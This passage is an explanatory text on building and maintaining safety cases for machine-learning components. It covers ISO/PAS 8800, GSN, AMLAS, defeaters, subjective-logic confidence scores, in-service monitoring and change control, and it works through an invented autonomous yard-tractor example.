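As well as links between failures and measures, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective and to set pass-or-fail criteria for every test case for an AI component. As in the stop-sign case, a separate team should create the verification data. For the tractor, that data should show different workers, clothes and nights from those in the new training images.

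The evidence for each measure has to show that the measure breaks the intended link. For the retraining, the team can compare the old and new models on the same unseen images of crouching people. For the thermal camera, the team has to run both sensors at once, because separate tests cannot show how often they fail together. For a monitor, the team has to introduce the fault and check that the vehicle stops in time. In their battery case, Skoglund and colleagues likewise assign fault-injection tests to mechanisms that compare redundant inputs or sensors.

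The 208 staged encounters in the tractor's row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the two sensors together miss at most 5% of crouching people, provided that both miss the dummy in no more than five encounters. A tractor with the expected joint miss rate of 1.45% would pass about nine times in ten. The dummies need to be warm, because the thermal camera would miss a cold dummy even where it would detect a person.

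If the tractor passes, the row may list a residual risk of at most 1/500 × 0.05 = 1 × 10⁻⁴. The lower figure of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ remains an expectation, and demonstrating it in ordinary operation would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

Staging the encounters saves most of this effort, but the result then depends on the estimate that the situation arises in 1 of 500 encounters. If the yard adds a winter night shift and the figure rises to 1 in 100, the same test can only support a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is five times the budget. The owner then has to reopen the row, even though neither sensor has changed.

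## Building and maintaining the safety argument

The tractor's row deals with one failure, but the yard's owner has to judge the whole machine. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why the machine is safe enough to use. Even a hundred rows like the tractor's would not provide that argument.

### A fragment in words

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws such an argument as a diagram of labelled boxes and arrows. Written out in words, with invented details, part of the tractor's argument could look like this:

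| Element | Tractor example | What it takes from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 (a claim) | The tractor's detection system meets its safety requirements in this yard | The requirements that the system analysis allocated to it |
| Context C1 | The tractor moves trailers at up to 10 km/h while people work nearby | The encompassing system and its concept of operations |
| Context C2 | Marked lanes, by day and night, in dry and wet weather | The operating conditions |
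| Assumption A1 | The system analysis has identified the right requirements | The assumptions |
| Strategy S1 | Argue over each known failure, and over timing; G1 needs every branch | The failures and insufficiencies |
| Goal G2 | In light below 10 lux, the two sensors together miss at most 5% of crouching people within 12 metres | The required behaviour, its target and the mitigation measure |
| Solution Sn1 (evidence) | The results of 208 staged encounters | The test that closes the row |
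| Goal G3 | The brakes receive each detection within 0.2 seconds | The timing requirement |

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one kind of arrow leads from a goal to whatever supports it, and another leads to its context and assumptions. Requirements on robustness and data become further goals below G2. G3 has no evidence yet, so it carries a diamond, which marks it as undeveloped. An assessor could easily overlook the same gap in a long written report.

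The context boxes limit what the claim covers. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Admission criteria differ between hospitals and change with demand, so a claim about the model means little unless it specifies the criteria of the hospital using it.

The strategy has to state that G1 needs every branch, because the arrows do not show this. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that GSN leaves it to expert judgement whether a goal needs all of its supporting goals or only one.

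Developers also have to start the argument early. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that car makers often assemble it just before release. Teams that do this tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues say this bias has led to severe incidents, and cite the British inquiry into the loss of the military aircraft Nimrod XV230.

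### AMLAS's six stages

AMLAS, the York guidance, builds the ML component's part of the safety case alongside the component itself. Paterson and colleagues describe its current form:

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
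| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team produced them |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data used |
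| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; the specification of the target computer | A log of deployment assumptions; a check of the target computer; integration test results |

Each stage also has an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks that the developers fill in with their own documents. A problem found in one stage can require changes to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in wet snow, the team may have to change the robustness requirements in stage 2 and collect more images in stage 3.

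Unlike training data, verification data don't have to be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues recommend that the people who gather them look for realistic cases likely to make the model fail. The model's score on these data is therefore a poor estimate of its average performance in service.

AMLAS takes the system safety requirements as given. Its first argument pattern explicitly assumes that the system safety process has identified the requirements for the component, and A1 states this assumption for the tractor. None of the six stages tests the assumption, so AMLAS would not catch an error in the requirements.

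Suppose the tractor's analysis includes a requirement to detect people within 12 metres but doesn't cover how they come into view. A worker steps out from behind a trailer, 2.5 metres ahead of the tractor. At 10 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the tractor needs 3.3 metres to stop. It hits the worker even though the detector reports the worker immediately and meets all its requirements.

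Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave this question out of the component's safety case. They expect the safety case for the whole system to address it with a full argument and evidence. An assessor should therefore ask for both safety cases.

### Whether the requirements are the right ones

Test results can support the claim that the component meets its requirements, but developers need other evidence that those requirements are the right ones. AMLAS covers part of this in stage 2, where developers argue that the ML requirements are a valid translation of the allocated requirements. In the stop-sign case, they would have to show that the precision threshold protects all three safety requirements.

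Independent review can start before any data exist, and it works best when the reviewers know the setting. The AI Clinician, for example, recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that its safety requirements were very difficult to define because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

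Engineers can test the requirements before the component exists by simulating a system that meets them, as Paterson and colleagues suggest. For the tractor, they could use an artificial detector that finds everyone within 12 metres. If the simulated tractor still hits the worker behind the trailer, it needs a speed limit of 8 km/h beside parked trailers, which would let it stop in 2.3 metres, rather than better detection. Engineers should also try a detector that only just meets its targets, with its permitted misses in the worst possible order. They will find the collision only if the simulation includes a worker who steps out from behind a trailer.

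Trials in the encompassing system can expose hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. During deployment, its team found that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on the map, a hazard that the design stages had missed. This would count as a success in a test of classification alone. The team therefore returned to the original hazard analysis.

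Comparison with human performance helps to justify the numerical targets. For the stop-sign detector, developers could base the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles on the record of a careful and competent driver. Such comparisons take a lot of data when accidents are rare. If human drivers in freight yards injured someone once in 200,000 hours, the tractor would have to run for about 600,000 hours without injuring anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. In a trial, the developers would have to count more common events, such as emergency stops near people, and argue that these predict injuries. The tractor could also match the human injury rate but hurt different people, for example if it avoided the accidents that tired drivers cause but hit more crouching workers.

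### Recording objections

Safety engineers call a recorded objection to part of an argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a report that both sensors missed a crouching worker. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim. For example, if every dummy in the 208 staged encounters wore a reflective vest, the tractor may still detect people in dark clothes, but the test provides no evidence that it does.

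*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a regular part of building the case. The developers first construct the positive argument, then look for objections, partly to counter their own confirmation bias, and finally examine the remaining doubts. They can refute a defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. For the vests, they could repeat the test with dark clothing, require vests in the yard, or record the doubt and have the owner accept it.

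*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an objection to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. For illustration, it assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how soon monitoring detects an attack, not whether it can. In a real safety case, someone would have to defend that assumption, because detecting an attack after more than a day would still make the claim false.

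To help developers search for objections, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts those found in published safety cases. No user studies have yet tested its categories.

A simple way to score progress is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that developers have resolved nine out of ten. The score doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team could also raise it by listing and resolving trivial defeaters while a serious one, such as a recent near miss, remains unresolved.

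### Putting numbers on uncertain evidence

Subjective logic describes the support for a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The next table compares an invented small test with a real one, in which a traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses the real test as evidence for a claim about the detector's performance.

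| Evidence | Measured recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 of 25 cones found | 96% | 0.889 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 2,334 of 2,440 cones found | 95.7% | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The two tests give almost the same recall, but the first leaves far more uncertainty. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply the same logic to judging whether quantitative evidence satisfies an ML safety requirement. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, argue that a single figure such as recall gives only a partial and indirect view of the risk. Their experiments showed that such figures tend to overestimate a model's performance.

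Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* illustrates this with a measured recall of 98%. Its cautious estimate of the recall is 96%, or about 95% when it also accounts for what is known about the model's calibration.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues extend the method to a whole GSN argument. Each goal, piece of evidence and link gets its own three numbers. Links need them because a true premise may not fully justify the conclusion. In their small example, where every link has a belief of 0.95, belief in the top goal is 0.86 with perfect evidence and 0.74 with mixed evidence. Doubt about an assumption lowers the result further. The example illustrates the calculation, but its inputs are invented, so it cannot show that the results are right.

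The obvious objection is that such figures look more precise than the evidence behind them. The examples give this objection a good deal of support:

- The cone detector's belief of 0.956 is close to the chance that it finds the next cone. It is not the probability that the detector meets its requirement, and it would be the same for any required recall. By a standard calculation from the same counts, the probability that the true recall exceeds 95% is about 93%, while for 97% it is well below 1%.
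- In the GSN example, perfect evidence gives a belief of 0.95 after one link and 0.91 after two. An engineer who splits one step into two to make the diagram clearer therefore lowers the result without learning anything about the system.
- The rule for combining evidence assumes independent sources. If a team enters two metrics from the same images as separate evidence, the uncertainty roughly halves although the team has collected nothing new. Herd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

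*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves hold that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. The numbers are still useful for finding the weakest part of an argument or comparing two versions of it. A top-level figure such as 0.86 should not be used as a pass mark, and it should be presented with the raw counts and open objections.

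### Deriving arguments from requirements, and scaling them up

Two developers can structure the safety argument for the same vehicle very differently, and an assessor may not know why either chose that structure. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, therefore start with ten requirements for the argument, based on the literature and their experience of writing and assessing such arguments. For example, the argument must cover the product, the process that produced it, the organisation's safety culture, and the period after release. It must also explain its terms to outsiders and show how the developers dealt with doubts about the argument.

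They built a general structure that satisfies these requirements and based it on a detailed GSN model from an automated-truck project. They published the structure but not the detailed model, and they did not test whether assessors find more errors with it.

The 2026 paper by Loba, Graubohm and colleagues adds a life cycle in which developers start with a general pattern for the safety argument, fill in its blanks, remove what doesn't apply and add what is missing. In their example, a truck must recognise when it has left its permitted conditions, such as by driving into heavy snow, and then bring itself to a safe state. The pattern covered the recognition, but the developers had to add the claim that the truck then acts on it. This shows that a template can omit a necessary claim, though Loba and colleagues call the example minimal, and it did not include a trial with a truck.

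In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, address the size of the safety argument. They divide a vehicle's life into 15 stages. For each stage, they ask about people, machines, methods, materials and environment, and how each was checked. This produces at least 150 sub-arguments, too many to draw by hand, so they built spreadsheets meant to feed a drawing tool.

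Chen and colleagues filled in three parts of the framework for Wayve's system, in which a single neural network does the whole driving task. These parts cover the documents behind the requirements, the people who test the system, and the methods used after release. For the test manager, the evidence is a résumé and a report that checks it against criteria for qualifications and experience. This evidence is relevant to whether the testing was competent, but none of the three parts includes results on how the car drives. The framework makes it harder to forget a topic, but it does not show that 150 completed sub-arguments are enough to establish that a car is safe. Chen and colleagues also did not measure whether the spreadsheets save time.

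In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates aimed mainly at generative AI and illustrate them with a system that evaluates government tenders. They also warn that a supplier may update a model without notice, which would leave the safety case describing a model no longer in use.

### When an assumption fails in service

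Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after release. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements while it runs and can trigger a switch to a backup. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable, as happened with the prostate system.

Engineers often link monitoring to the safety argument with a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that they attach to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, introduced the idea.

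Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use such an indicator to update the cone detector's belief figure as the car drives. The monitor examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation in every frame where the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Clean frames raise confidence slowly, but violations cut it immediately, by much more than the evidence alone would justify. For example, simply adding two bad frames and eight good ones to the original 2,440 results would lower belief by less than 0.001, but their rule moves roughly a sixth of the belief to disbelief.

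Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this to get a prompt response. The result is better understood as an alarm than as an estimate of performance. They tested it only in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. A car on the road would need another sensor or later checks by people to know what its detector had missed.

The yard tractor example shows how to respond to an alarm. After the winter night shift starts, the safety manager finds 12 cases of someone crouching in poor light in 1,200 encounters. The assumed rate of 1 in 500 predicts 2.4. If that rate were correct, 12 or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 samples of this size, so the assumption is false.

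The manager follows the trace from the assumption to every claim that depends on it. The claim that the site misses at most 1 person in 10,000 encounters has lost its support. The claim that the two sensors miss at most 5% of crouching people is unaffected, because it concerns what happens once someone is crouching in poor light. Nobody has to repeat the 208 staged encounters, but the team has three possible responses:

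- **Restrict.** The tractor stops driving itself in light below 10 lux. This can take effect the same evening, if the light sensor works and its place in the yard is sensible.
- **Retrain.** With 1 such case in 100 encounters, the sensors together may miss at most 1% of crouching people, whereas the team expected 1.45%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 staged encounters without a miss. A tractor that missed only 0.5% would pass that test less than a quarter of the time, so a larger test that allows a few misses would be better. The new model also reopens every other row.
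- **Withdraw.** The yard returns to human drivers if the team cannot find a restriction that it can enforce, or does not understand the failure.

It makes sense to restrict the tractor's use first and then decide whether retraining is worthwhile. Either way, the team has to revise the context, assumption and evidence in the safety case before the tractor drives itself at night again.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues describe recalibrating the indicator's threshold as another response. This can be right early in a vehicle's use, when the first thresholds were partly guesses. It is also the easiest way to silence an alarm, so someone outside the project should review the reasons. They add that a deployed system should never have an invalid safety argument. This is hard to achieve. The tractor's argument, for example, was invalid from the first night of the winter shift until the manager counted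 the cases.

### Agreeing changes in advance

In aviation and road transport, retraining a model generally requires a new assessment. Under EASA's guidance, a system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the declared conditions, but the first issue of ED-324 excludes models that adapt in service. Flight data can therefore help train a better version, but the aircraft keeps the old one until the design change is approved.

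Loba and colleagues note that the EU already requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles. For the period after release, Chen and colleagues draw on ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for automated driving. Its post-release stages are monitoring, incident handling, change management, and updates and maintenance. Before an update, the manufacturer assesses its effect on safety, repeats the relevant tests and revises the safety case. This procedure covers any change, but it does not give the manufacturer advance approval for particular changes.

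Since the end of 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

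Such a plan helps with a learned component because the authority examines the test and the pass mark before anyone knows how the new model performs. A similar plan for the tractor could allow retraining on new images of crouching people, provided the new model passes every earlier test and a new one from an independent team. It could not cover the winter night shift, which changes the conditions of use, or an unforeseen hazard like the one in the prostate system. In those cases the team would still have to return to the hazard analysis and seek a new decision.
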